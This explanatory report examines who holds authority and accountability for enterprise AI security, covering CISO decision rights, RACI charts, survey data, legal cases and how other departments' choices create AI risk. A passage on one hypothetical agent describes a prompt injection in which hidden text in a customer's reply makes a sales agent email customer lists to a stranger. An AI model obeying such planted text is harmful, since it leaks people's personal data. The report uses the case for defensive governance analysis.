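# Organisational authority and cross-functional governance for enterprise AI security

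## What does authority over AI security mean inside a company?

Enterprise AI security means protecting the AI systems an organisation builds, buys or uses, and the data and other systems they can reach. In many large organisations, the chief information security officer (CISO) leads this work, but much of the risk comes from other people's decisions. Business teams choose what to use AI for, data teams open or close access to records, lawyers and buyers settle contracts, and engineers connect the software. Authority over AI security concerns who may make these decisions, who has to follow them, and who is accountable when one goes wrong.

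### The CISO's job and the reach of AI security

In a Deloitte survey, 49% of organisations reported having a chief information security officer (CISO) in 2026, up from 31% in 2023. The 2026 figure comes from 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more. Deloitte is a consultancy that sells advice to CISOs.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's official description of the top security job, *Executive Cybersecurity Leadership*, includes "authority to make and execute decisions that impact an organization broadly", such as approving policy. The 37 tasks it lists are more modest. The executive assesses risks, writes strategy, manages the security budget and staff, checks whether safeguards work, responds to incidents and advises senior management. On policy, the tasks include developing recommendations and coordinating the approval process.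 None of the tasks includes the power to refuse another department's purchase, stop its product release, or accept a risk on the organisation's behalf.

AI security extends well beyond the CISO's own department. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers AI systems, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. It treats the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI, as separate subjects. It also warns that AI systems behave less predictably than other computer systems, and that some weaknesses are in the model or its training data, where they are hard to fix. A company that rents its model from a supplier cannot repair such a flaw and can only limit what the model can access. The draft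 was still unfinished in late 2026, when NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, gave its status as "Reviewing Comments".

### Responsibility, accountability and authority

Responsibility, accountability and authority have distinct meanings here, though everyday speech uses them almost interchangeably. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, such as an analyst's duty to read an AI system's activity logs. Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, whoever did the work. It falls, for example, on the executive who must explain to the board why nobody noticed a theft. Authority is the recognised power to make a decision that others must follow, such as the power to order the system offline and have that order carried out. One person may hold all three, or they may be split among several people.

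People and organisations remain accountable for work done by software. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the case of an airline whose chatbot promised a customer something that its bereavement policy did not allow. A Canadian ruling made the airline pay $812.02. The same principle extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools rather than only producing text. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) devotes a chapter of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* to making humans "meaningfully accountable". The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia summarises the framework as saying that the organisations and humans responsible remain accountable for what their agents do, though this gets harder when an agent's actions emerge from its interactions and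 follow no fixed logic. Megas and colleagues also want a human to bear responsibility for each AI system's actions, but they let the organisation decide who that is.

Authority is usually divided into separate decision rights. A decision right is a named person's or body's power to approve, refuse, pause or set conditions on a specified kind of action. A CISO may have decision rights over network connections but not over software purchases.

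Advice, vetoes, approval powers and gates are easy to confuse. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore. Someone with a veto can stop a proposal but cannot make it go ahead. Someone with approval power must say yes before a proposal can go ahead. If the person holding the power is busy or never hears of a project, the project goes ahead under a veto but is held up under an approval rule. Companies enforce approval rules with gates, which are points in a process, such as a purchase or software release, that nobody can pass without the required approval.

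Risk acceptance is the fourth, and the one most often left vague. It is a recorded decision to proceed despite a known risk, signed by someone entitled to make it. The risk owner decides whether to take the risk and answers for the result. US federal agencies have a formal version of this. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines the signatory as an official with the power to "formally assume responsibility" for running a system whose risk is acceptable. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a senior official must decide whether the security and privacy risk is acceptable, and the authorisation package includes the security plan, the assessment reports and a list of planned fixes. *Security Authorization*, a page by the security vendor Tenable, reproduces older NIST wording that describes these officials as either overseeing the system's budget or taking responsibility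 for the operations it supports.

In the federal scheme, the person who signs for a risk either can pay for repairs or needs the system to work. Private companies don't have to copy this arrangement. A business head who signs for a risk has to weigh it against the benefit, which a security team sees only indirectly. But business heads also have targets to meet, which gives them a motive to sign too easily. Letting the CISO sign removes that motive but separates the decision about risk from responsibility for the budget and the benefit.

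### RACI charts and the three lines model

Companies commonly record who does what in a RACI chart, a grid with tasks down the side, roles across the top and a letter in each cell. Those responsible (R) do the work, the one accountable (A) answers for it and signs it off, those consulted (C) give their opinion when asked, and those informed (I) are told what happened. Many users of the method insist on a single A per task, and CoSAI adopts the same principle for AI systems, with "exactly one accountable party per activity".

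Huang and Huang (2024), in *AI Organizational Responsibilities*, a working draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, fill in such charts for AI. One task is to make sure that an AI system's data is genuine and that the company has the consent it needs to use it. They make the data management team responsible and the chief data officer accountable. The legal and compliance departments are consulted. The security team is only informed, so the people who defend the system have no formal say in this task. Huang and Huang offer their roles as a starting point and expect companies to adapt them.

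In a RACI chart, A (accountable) covers both answering for the work and signing it off, on the assumption that one person does both. If a company gives the CISO the A for "AI security" while sales, procurement and engineering keep the sign-off on every purchase and release, the CISO has the duty without the matching power, and the chart doesn't show the gap. RACI also has no letter for a veto, so someone marked C (consulted) can object strongly and still be overruled.

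Some variants partly fix this. DACI has a letter for approvers, and PARIS has one for people whose sign-off a task requires. Deloitte recommends a decision-rights map that specifies who can approve an AI deployment, who can pause or restrict it, and whom to consult or inform. It also recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner. Listing the authority to pause separately is useful because the person who approves a system may not be the right one to stop it outside working hours. Deloitte presents no test of the map.

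While a RACI chart deals with single tasks, the three lines model sorts roles across a whole organisation. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) developed it from an older scheme called the three lines of defence, and updated the paper in 2024. People in first-line roles provide products and services and manage the risks of doing so. Those in second-line roles provide expertise and support on risk, and monitor and challenge how it is managed. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance to management and to the governing body, usually a board. To stay independent, auditors do not make the management decisions they later examine.

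The IIA lists information and technology security among the objectives of second-line roles, which puts much of a CISO's work there. It lists monitoring, advice, guidance, testing, analysis and reporting as second-line activities, but not a power to stop things, so "challenge" in this sense is weaker than it may sound. Managing risk remains a first-line job even where the law requires second-line leaders to report to the board. The lines describe roles, so one team can work in both. For example, a security department does first-line work when it runs the company's login system and second-line work when it reviews another team's project. Still, under this model, the owner of a sales tool's risk would be in the sales department.

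### One AI agent, eight decisions

At a hypothetical company that sells office equipment, the sales team wants an AI agent to read customer records, write follow-up emails and send them. Great Gu writes in an opinion article, *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, that enterprise AI more often starts with a practical business request, such as this one, than with a well-designed governance process. Gu heads information security in China for the consumer health company Haleon and is writing from experience.

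The table lists the decisions in their usual order. The assignments are typical, but companies differ. The last column marks the areas the CISO controls.

| Decision | What it settles | Who usually takes it | The CISO's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use case | Whether the agent drafts emails for a salesperson or sends them itself | Head of sales | Advice |
| 2. Data access | Which customer records the agent may read | Chief data officer or the owner of the customer database | Advice |
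| 3. Vendor contract | Which supplier to use, and what it may do with the data | Procurement and legal | Advice, after a security review |
| 4. Legal basis | Which ground in data-protection law allows this use of the records | Legal and privacy | Hears the result |
| 5. Integration | How the agent logs in to the database and mail system, and what it may do there | Engineering or IT | **Control** of login and logging standards; engineers build the connection |
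| 6. Release | When the agent starts writing to real customers | Head of sales, with engineering | Advice, unless security has an approval gate |
| 7. Monitoring | Who watches the agent, and for what | Sales for quality, security for attacks | **Control** of the watch for attacks |
| 8. Shutdown | When to switch the agent off | Head of sales for retirement, security in an emergency | **Control** of the emergency cut-off |

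The early decisions matter most because they determine most of what could go wrong, and the CISO's colleagues make them before the CISO's team starts monitoring the logs. A salesperson can catch a bad email only if the agent drafts emails rather than sending them itself. The decision about data access limits the possible loss, since an agent that can read only one salesperson's accounts cannot leak the whole customer base. The contract matters for years afterwards, and Gu would ask a vendor whether it trains its models on customer data, how long it keeps prompts and outputs, and what evidence it can give an auditor.

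The CISO's controls matter mainly because other people's decisions depend on them. Gu gives the example of a company that approves an AI tool for internal productivity but not for customer complaints or health information. Unless access settings and monitoring reflect that limit, employees can use the tool for anything without being noticed. But the security team can enforce only limits that someone has set, and only on tools it knows about. If someone in sales signs up for the agent with a company credit card and tells nobody, the agent becomes shadow AI, an AI tool used at work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. That employee has then made most of the eight decisions, probably without realising it.

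Suppose someone posing as a customer replies to an email sent by the approved version. The reply contains hidden text that the agent takes for an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The agent then emails a list of other customers to a stranger.

CoSAI works through a similar case, in which a prompt injection makes a chatbot expose personal data. The model provider is accountable for how susceptible the model is to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for the isolation that limits the damage, and the application developer for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The company that deploys the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, choosing what the chatbot may read, and planning how to respond to incidents. This division is much clearer than the usual exchange of blame,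 but it treats the deploying company as a single party. In the office-equipment company, several parties shared those responsibilities. The data team classified the records, the data owner opened them to the agent at the request of sales, and the CISO was responsible only for the incident plan.

Real incidents can also involve failures within the CISO's own remit. *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* (Srinivasan and Rao, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which an agent integration gave an attacker access to more than 700 Salesforce environments, where companies keep customer records. The access lasted ten days without setting off an alert, and a CISO can fairly be held accountable for missing alerts.

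If the board of the office-equipment company calls in its CISO after the leak, some of its questions will be about how fast the security team noticed, how quickly it cut the agent off and whether the login standards were sound. The rest will be about why the agent was allowed to send emails unsupervised, why it could read such a wide range of records and why it went live when it did. The CISO could advise on those decisions but other people made them, so the CISO would have to answer for an outcome that depended on choices made by others.

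## Who is held accountable for AI risk today?

Surveys disagree widely on how often CISOs are held accountable for AI. In *The CISO Report* from Splunk, which sells security software, 96% of CISOs are "responsible for AI governance and risk management". The research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 650 CISOs in nine countries for the report in July and August 2025.

An October 2026 study by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and the executive recruiter Artico Search found evidence to the contrary. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the CISO holds primary accountability for AI governance at 26% of companies with revenues under $1 billion, 11% of those between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 7% of those above $10 billion. Across the 514 CISOs who were asked about AI, the share works out at about 18%.

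### Why one survey finds 96% and another 18%

Question wording probably explains most of the gap. Splunk doesn't publish its question, but it reports AI governance next to secure software development (85%) and the security of connected devices and industrial equipment (67%), which looks like a list on which CISOs marked every duty they have. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the same survey, describes leaders who "take on AI governance", which also suggests a growing workload. IANS and Artico asked who holds *primary* accountability, a question to which each company can give only one answer.

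Both figures can be true of the same company. A CISO who reviews AI tools for security flaws has a responsibility for AI risk and could truthfully say so to Splunk, while telling IANS that the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's IT, is the one accountable. Splunk goes too far when it uses its 96% figure to call CISOs the "de facto AI policy leaders" of their organisations. Its report describes CISOs as taking part in cross-functional committees that vet proposed uses of AI, which is a smaller role than leading them.

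Splunk's yes-or-no question also doesn't show how much AI security work a CISO oversees. *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) covers a salary survey that lists seven separate AI security functions a CISO may oversee. A CISO who oversaw one of them and a CISO who oversaw all seven might both have answered yes to Splunk. US CISOs who oversaw all seven were twice as likely to get a raise of more than 10%.

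Company size also matters, but it can't explain the whole gap. Splunk doesn't report the size of its respondents' companies. Even if all 650 respondents worked at companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, where CISOs are most likely to own AI governance, the IANS figures imply that about 26% would hold primary accountability, still 70 points below Splunk's figure.

The countries surveyed are a fairly weak explanation for Splunk's 96% figure. Its respondents came from the United States, three European countries and five in Asia and the Pacific, and national habits may well differ. But only about 26 of the 650 respondents didn't report the duty, so one or two countries with unusual job descriptions could not account for the result.

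Timing could account for a few points of the difference. IANS and Artico added the AI questions in 2026, so the two sets of answers are up to a year or so apart, and some companies appointed AI executives in between. For timing to explain the whole difference, roughly four in five companies would have had to take the job away from their CISO within that period. If anything, CISOs were being told that the job should be theirs. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), published in April, argued that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO" because security leaders combine technical depth, experience with risk and a view across departments. Those are reasons to think CISOs would be good at the job, but IANS's own figures six months later showed that most of them didn't have it.

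Both sponsors sell to CISOs, and telling CISOs that they have a large AI mandate flatters them. The IANS and Artico result is the less flattering of the two and comes from a more exact question, which are both reasons to give it more weight. Its main weakness is that only CISOs answered. A CIO or chief executive at the same companies might have named someone else, quite possibly the CISO.

### Who owns AI governance at each size of company

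The table lists the executives who most often hold primary accountability, with the share Hinton reports for each. The CAIO (chief AI officer) column includes heads of AI.

| Company revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO | CIO | CAIO or head of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | **26%** | 20% | Not given |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | **38%** | Not given |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | **22%** |

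The fall in the CISO's share between small and mid-size companies is too large to be chance, but other differences in the table are less certain. Among the largest companies, 16 CISOs (22%) named the chief AI officer and 13 (18%) named the CIO, a difference of only three people. The CISO's lead at small companies, 26% to 20%, could also be chance. It is fair to conclude that CISOs at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue seldom own AI governance, and that no other single executive has clearly taken it over at the largest companies.

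The pattern may arise because smaller companies have fewer executives to choose from. A company with no chief AI officer and a small IT department may make the CISO responsible for AI because nobody else has dealt with technology risk. The study recorded who has the job but didn't test this explanation.

Between 15% and 19% of CISOs, depending on company size, told IANS and Artico that no single executive is accountable for AI risk. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives the range as 14% to 19%. Either way, the share is about one in six and hardly varies with company size, so the problem doesn't seem to go away as companies grow.

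The answer option "No single executive" is broader than Hinton's headline that no executive owns AI governance at all. Some of these companies may have left the matter unassigned, while others may have given it to a committee or deliberately split it between, say, the CIO and the general counsel. Such a split breaks CoSAI's recommended rule of one accountable party per activity, but it is a different failing from having nobody in charge, and the answer option doesn't distinguish between them.

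Large companies have created AI security jobs faster than they have settled who is accountable for AI. Among companies with $10 billion or more in revenue, 65% have a head of AI security, 18% as a dedicated post and 47% combined with another leadership job. Nick Kakolowski, who directs research at IANS, told Hinton that it was the new role respondents mentioned most. Artico makes money by filling such posts, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm for the trend somewhat, but the figures come from CISOs.

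The gap between small and large companies is narrower than press coverage may suggest. Coker reports the role at 6% of companies under $1 billion, 9% of mid-size companies and 65% of the largest. Hinton's account shows that the 6% covers only dedicated posts, and that another 38% of small companies combine the role with a different job. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 44% against 65%. The 9% for mid-size companies probably counts only dedicated posts as well.

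Hinton describes a head of AI security as "a security leader responsible for AI risk". Adding one gives the security department more capacity, but no authority to decide which AI systems the company buys or releases. Among the largest companies, nearly two-thirds have filled the role, but only 7% of CISOs hold primary accountability for AI governance.

Boards have moved more slowly. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the smaller ones have fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and between 43% and 48% have no plans for one. A board without such a committee can still deal with AI in its audit or risk committee, but few boards have a body whose main job is to ask who is accountable for AI.

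*AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (IANS, 2026), a separate survey of 113 CISOs by the same two firms, found that 66% of their organisations have a stand-alone AI policy and 60% keep a formal register of approved AI tools. Far fewer have the means to enforce these measures: 31% log and monitor the prompts people send to AI systems, and 19% have defences against prompt injection. About 71% have never tested their AI systems by attacking them.

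IANS attributes this to business teams deploying AI first, which "left security teams responsible for decisions they didn't make". But a CISO can't blame colleagues for all of the delay, because logging and attack detection belong to the CISO's own department in most companies, and IANS concedes that many of the tools are immature. However, Jeff Brown, an adviser on the IANS faculty, says the most common gap he sees is the lack of a defined risk appetite, meaning a statement of how much risk the company is willing to take. The CISO can draft such a statement, but it has little force until the executives who take the risks agree to it.

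### Who takes the blame after a breach

Companies often make one person responsible for AI governance and blame another for a breach. In the survey behind Fastly's *The AI Speed Tax* (2026), 73% of respondents said their organisation holds the CISO ultimately responsible when a breach occurs. Sapio Research ran the online survey in the last quarter of 2025 for Fastly, which sells web security and content delivery services. The respondents were 2,000 IT decision-makers with influence over cybersecurity at large organisations in the Americas, Europe, Asia-Pacific and Japan.

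This question covered breaches of any kind, and the respondents were IT decision-makers, possibly few of them CISOs, so its results can't be subtracted from the IANS figures. Together, the two studies still suggest how the mismatch arises. At least in companies above $1 billion, a CIO or chief AI officer is most often accountable for an AI system while it is being chosen and launched. If the system then leaks customer records, that counts as a breach, and the CISO is usually accountable for breaches.

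Even after a breach, it is often unclear who is responsible. In Fastly's survey, 43% of respondents thought it was clear who was responsible for incidents and another 43% thought it wasn't. The work is also spread across teams, with IT operations helping to manage incidents at 69% of organisations and the cybersecurity team at 64%.

Fastly also compares companies that call themselves "AI-first" with the rest. These firms say they built AI into their core processes from the outset, whether as a publicly declared aim or an informal one. About 74% of the sample claimed the label, so it is not very selective and the comparison group is small.

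| | AI-first | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| CISO ultimately responsible for a breach | 79% | 57% |
| Unclear who is responsible for incident response | 51% | 23% |
| AI directly exploited in the latest incident | 44% | 6% |
| Average time to recover from an incident | 6.8 months | 3.9 months |
| Cost of incidents as a share of annual revenue | 3.13% | 1.33% |

The report's most revealing result comes from combining the top two rows. Since 79% and 51% add up to 130%, at least 30% of AI-first companies hold the CISO ultimately responsible for breaches and are also unclear about who is responsible for responding to them. The overlap could be as high as 51%. Among other organisations, the two shares add up to only 80%, so there may be no overlap.

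Unclear ownership may not be the cause of the slower recovery and higher cost. AI-first companies probably differ from the others in size, industry and system complexity, and Fastly doesn't report adjusting for any of this. The causation could also run the other way, since people who have just been through a long and expensive incident may be more inclined to say that nobody knew who was in charge. A company that uses more AI also has more AI to exploit, and that alone would explain part of the difference between 44% and 6%.

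The report's summary gives 34% as the share of AI-first companies that had AI directly exploited in their last incident, but the body gives 44%. The summary figure needs correcting before anyone reuses it, because it is most likely the total for all companies, mislabelled as AI-first. If 74% of the sample is AI-first, then 44% of that group and 6% of the rest make about 34% overall.

In the newer survey, 82% of respondents say that the CISO takes an active part in incident response, and 74% say that this involvement has grown over the past year. 94% of organisations changed their policies in response to CISOs' growing accountability. A year earlier, a Fastly survey of 1,800 decision-makers found that 93% of organisations were working to reduce their CISO's liability risk. The specific changes are more informative than these near-unanimous figures. In the newer survey, 45% offered more legal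 support to security staff, 44% gave the CISO a seat in strategic decisions and 42% promised closer scrutiny of what the company discloses about its security.

Fewer than half of organisations offered a seat in strategic decisions, which comes closest to authority. With that seat, the CISO in the earlier example could argue against an agent that sends emails unsupervised, but the head of sales could still overrule the objection.

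### Two cases that made liability personal

Someone held responsible for a breach usually faces a difficult board meeting or loses their job. If they are also legally liable, a court or regulator can punish them personally. Splunk found that 78% of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents in 2025, up from 56% a year earlier. Fastly says the law is moving towards personal liability, citing the EU's NIS2 directive, which allows authorities to suspend executives temporarily.

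Two American cases did much to create the worry. Neither involved AI.

Joe Sullivan was chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in November 2016, when hackers wrote to say they had copied its data. They had records on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach, and Sullivan had testified to it under oath days earlier.

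Prosecutors alleged that Sullivan then hid the new theft from the FTC. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber made the breach public a year later, under a new chief executive. In October 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing someone else's serious crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

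The other case concerned SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks. Attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code into one of its updates, which thousands of customers installed. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and Tim Brown, who had led its security work.

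The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had defrauded investors by overstating the company's security and playing down weaknesses they knew about. Much of its evidence came from the company's own files, including a 2018 presentation that described the company's remote access set-up as "not very secure". In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what the company disclosed after the attack, but let the SEC continue with fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website. In November 2025 the SEC dropped those claims too and cannot bring them again. The case ended without a finding or a penalty against Brown.

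CISOs answered Splunk's survey a few months after Sullivan lost his appeal and a few months before the SEC dropped its case against Brown, so the 78% figure may reflect concern near its peak. Splunk doesn't publish the wording of this question either, and "concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to fear of prosecution.

Sullivan's crime was concealment, and the SEC accused Brown of misleading investors. Neither man faced punishment simply for failing to stop an attack or for another department's risky decision. The cases are therefore no precedent for the prosecution a CISO might fear after a sales team carelessly connects an AI agent to the customer database.

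The SolarWinds case is still a warning for AI. Suppose a company's website promises that security reviews every AI tool before use, and the CISO approved that promise. If departments buy tools on company credit cards without review, and the CISO knows it, the promise is false and the CISO is one of the people who vouched for it. The CISO's lack of control over other departments then becomes a personal legal problem, because whether the promise is true depends on what those departments do.

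### Legal protection or a clearer division of duties

Companies can respond to this exposure by protecting the CISO against legal consequences, for instance with directors' and officers' insurance, a promise to pay legal costs, or access to an independent lawyer. They can also change who makes decisions and who is accountable for what, so that the CISO carries less of other people's risk.

In *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, Fastly's CISO Marshall Erwin (2026) argues that boards should decide before an incident which teams own which risks. After an incident, a board should ask whether the organisation gave the CISO the means to fix a known problem and, if the fix was put off, who accepted the risk. Erwin accepts that legal support and better disclosure processes have a place, but says they "do not patch systems", change engineering decisions or pay for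 repairs.

Erwin supports this with a figure from Fastly's survey, in which 62% said that shared responsibility improves incident response times. That figure reflects respondents' opinions, not measured response times. Sharing responsibility can only help if everyone knows what they are responsible for, but in the rest of the survey it seems to go together with confusion about responsibility.

The trade press often calls for a CISO's authority to match their accountability. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) attributes this view to several experts. Fastly's *Accountability Without Control Is Breaking Security Leadership*, an undated company blog post, says "Accountability sits with the CISO. Control sits across the organization." The post recommends Fastly's own firewall and bot management products, which would help a security team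 see and block traffic but would give it no say over what other departments buy or build.

The case for legal protection is stronger than Erwin allows, as Brown's experience shows. Brown spent two years as a defendant in a federal lawsuit that ended without any finding of wrongdoing, and a chart of decision rights would not have paid for the lawyers. An internal division of duties can serve as evidence of who decided what, but it doesn't bind a regulator. The SEC can still sue the person whose name is on a statement and leave the company's chart to be considered at trial. Legal protection also takes effect immediately, whereas moving decision rights between departments may take years or never happen.

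Insurance for CISOs generally doesn't cover deliberate crime once a court has established it, so it would have been little help to Sullivan after the verdict. Clearer duties wouldn't have helped him much either, since the jury convicted him for his own conduct. And if a company insures its CISO and changes nothing else, the CISO is safer but customers face the same risk as before, because the AI agent can still read the whole customer database.

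Written records, which a clear division of duties requires, can protect a CISO or be used against one. A signed risk acceptance shows that security gave a warning and that a business head chose to go ahead. But in its SolarWinds complaint, the SEC used internal warnings as proof that people knew of the weaknesses while the company advertised good security. A company that starts recording its AI risks properly therefore has to check its public statements against those records. The closer scrutiny of disclosures that 42% of organisations promised Fastly would help with this, though Erwin dismisses such measures as little more than self-protection.

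A sensible company would both give its CISO legal protection and divide duties more clearly, since the two deal with different harms. Legal protection covers a CISO who acted properly and gets sued anyway, while a clearer division of duties makes it more likely that somebody with the power to fix a problem also has a reason to. If a company can manage only one at first, the division of duties does more for security, though a CISO considering a job offer might reasonably ask for the insurance first.

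Fastly has tried a fairly strict division of responsibility. According to Fortune (2025), the chief product officer or the engineering leader decides whether to spend money on addressing a cyber risk, and Erwin, the CISO, advises them. Erwin told the magazine that accountability can't rest on one person "who doesn't fully own the decision and the resources". The arrangement follows the three lines model closely, but the CISO gives up the final say, which CISOs who ask for more authority may not like. Disagreements are likely to be frequent, since 71% of CISOs in Splunk's survey named a mismatch in risk appetite as an obstacle to working with other executives. At Fastly, the product or engineering chief settles such disagreements and is accountable for the result if the CISO turns out to have been right.

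## Why can the security leader not control data, legal, procurement and engineering decisions?

Fastly deliberately made its CISO an adviser. Many other CISOs have much the same role without anyone having planned it, because data, legal, procurement and engineering teams were already making the relevant decisions before AI arrived. Each team had good reasons to make them, and companies mostly reward these teams for things other than preventing attacks.

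ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious* covers a speech at the 2026 RSAC security conference, where Vintz called AI ownership "very fractured". Data scientists own the models, an operations team runs them, product teams build them into what the company sells, and legal handles compliance. Security comes last and defends systems that it neither designed nor fully controls. Tenable sells software for finding security weaknesses, so Vintz had something to gain from alarming the audience, but the division of labour he described is familiar.

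### Data teams and old permissions

The chief data officer's team and the departments that collected the records decide which data an AI system may read, how long to keep it and how sensitive to rate it. They make these decisions because they know what the records mean. Gu credits data teams with understanding lineage (where data came from), quality (how reliable it is) and classification (how carefully to treat it). A security analyst who sees a column headed "status 4" can't tell whether it records a late delivery or a medical condition.

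Companies tend to judge data teams by how much the business uses its data. A team can report each database it connects to an AI assistant as a success, but it has nothing measurable to report when it refuses to connect one.

The data team often misses risks created by permissions granted years ago. Suppose a folder of salary reviews has been open to all staff since 2019 because nobody checked its settings. Few employees would find it by browsing, but an AI assistant that searches everything its user may open can find it in seconds, without anyone making a new decision about access.

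For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian infrastructure organisations. One gave the example of AI analysis that revealed "what someone else is getting paid" without breaking any access rule. This is awkward for a CISO because the security controls all worked. The employee had a valid login, the company had approved the tool, and the logs show nothing unusual. The mistake was in the permissions, which are the responsibility of the data's owner.

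### Legal approval

Lawyers and privacy officers settle contract terms, decide which legal ground covers a use of personal data, and advise on what the company must tell customers and regulators. Because a contract binds the whole company, only a few people are allowed to approve one. Executives also have more reason to accept a refusal from lawyers than from the CISO, since ignoring the lawyers may mean breaking the law and ignoring the CISO usually breaks only an internal policy.

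Companies want their lawyers to keep them out of court without delaying business. When legal review of a contract takes six weeks, the people waiting to sign it complain, and a lawyer who has found the use lawful and the terms acceptable has little reason to hold it longer.

But a lawful use can still be unsafe. Gu would ask an AI supplier whether it deletes embeddings when the customer deletes the original documents. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and AI search tools rely on them. A lawyer can obtain a written promise to delete them, but only a technical test can show whether the product deletes them. If the security team's assessment is only advice, the company can sign before anyone has run the test. Colleagues may then take the signed contract as proof that somebody has checked everything.

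### A $7,200 purchase that nobody reviews

Procurement decides which suppliers the company pays, at what price and after which checks. Companies centralise this work to get better prices and to stop one person from both choosing a supplier and approving the payment, which would make fraud easier. Buyers earn credit for savings and quick delivery. To save time, they commonly run the full set of checks only on large purchases.

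A marketing department might want an AI writing assistant for 40 people at $15 a month each, which comes to $7,200 a year. If the company sends purchases to security for review only when they cost $25,000 a year or more, this one goes ahead without a security review.

The price does not depend on what data the tool receives. Marketing would pay $7,200 whether it used the assistant to polish slogans or pasted in the company's entire archive of customer complaints. At $15 a seat, the purchase would not reach the threshold until it covered 139 users. If three other departments bought the same tool on the same terms, the total would be $28,800, but there would still be no review if procurement looked at each order separately. A free version would not go through procurement at all.

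The threshold makes some sense, because a review that takes 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour costs $2,000, more than a quarter of the $7,200 annual subscription. Price was also a rough guide to the importance of older kinds of software, since a system that held all the customer records was usually expensive. With cheap AI tools, price no longer indicates importance. The contract may not help much after a leak either, because many software suppliers limit their liability to a year's fees, which in this case would give the company at most $7,200.

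*Beyond the Firewall*, a 2026 study by Simon Learmount of Cambridge Judge Business School, produced with the security company ISTARI, reports similar experiences. It draws on interviews with 23 people, including CISOs, directors and regulators. The deputy CISO of a multinational bank complained that traders sign up for online software in minutes and that "IT hears about it when the invoice lands". By then the tool may have been in use for a month.

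If every purchase went to security, the team would have too many suppliers to examine closely. A chief risk officer told Learmount that their financial group had 3,000 suppliers, so even if only 1% had poor security, that would leave "30 doors open". Many security teams send out standard questionnaires instead, which one interviewee dismissed as "security theatre".

### Engineering and the release date

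Engineers choose how an AI system connects to other software, what it may do there and which settings it runs with. They and the product managers decide when it is ready. Engineers make these decisions because they write the code and have to repair it when it fails. Their managers reward them for shipping features on time.

Engineering decisions can introduce risk through small technical choices that nobody thinks of as risk decisions. Suppose an engineer working on the office-equipment company's sales agent needs an account through which the agent can read customer records. A read-only account would take another team three days to set up, so the engineer uses an existing one that can also change and delete records. This account meets the CISO's standards, which require a named account and a log of its activity, but it makes the agent far more dangerous than it needs to be.

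*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a conceptual paper on who holds decision-making power in organisations, warns against documenting human approvals carefully while leaving the set-up of AI agents to "vendor defaults and individual engineering decisions". It argues that the party that gains most from a lack of scrutiny should not control the set-up. An engineering team with a launch deadline is such a party. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

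Full security and IT approval seems to be the exception when AI agents go live. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on the identities and permissions of AI systems, cites a survey in which only 14.4% of respondents reported that agents go live with full approval. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of agents start work without adequate review. This overstates the result, because the survey counted respondents rather than agents, and a company that partly reviews its agents would also fall outside the 14.4%.

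One of Learmount's interviewees, who leads security work within software development at a financial start-up, blamed the board, which "preaches resilience, then rewards speed-to-market above all". As a result, according to the report, project teams bypass security gates to meet launch dates. The interviewee also said that if they missed a sprint review, the regular meeting where developers show their latest work, "risk appears in production". So even a security specialist working alongside developers may depend on being in the right meeting to catch risks. Both remarks come from one person at one start-up, where speed probably matters more than at a bank.

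Engineers sometimes see the danger but can't do much about it. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) argues that senior executives can respond to a warning by deciding to stop using a system, pay for a repair or accept the risk, whereas people lower down often lack the authority to do any of these. An engineer who thinks the sales agent has too much access can tell a manager, but the manager also has to meet a launch date.

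### AI that arrives without a purchase

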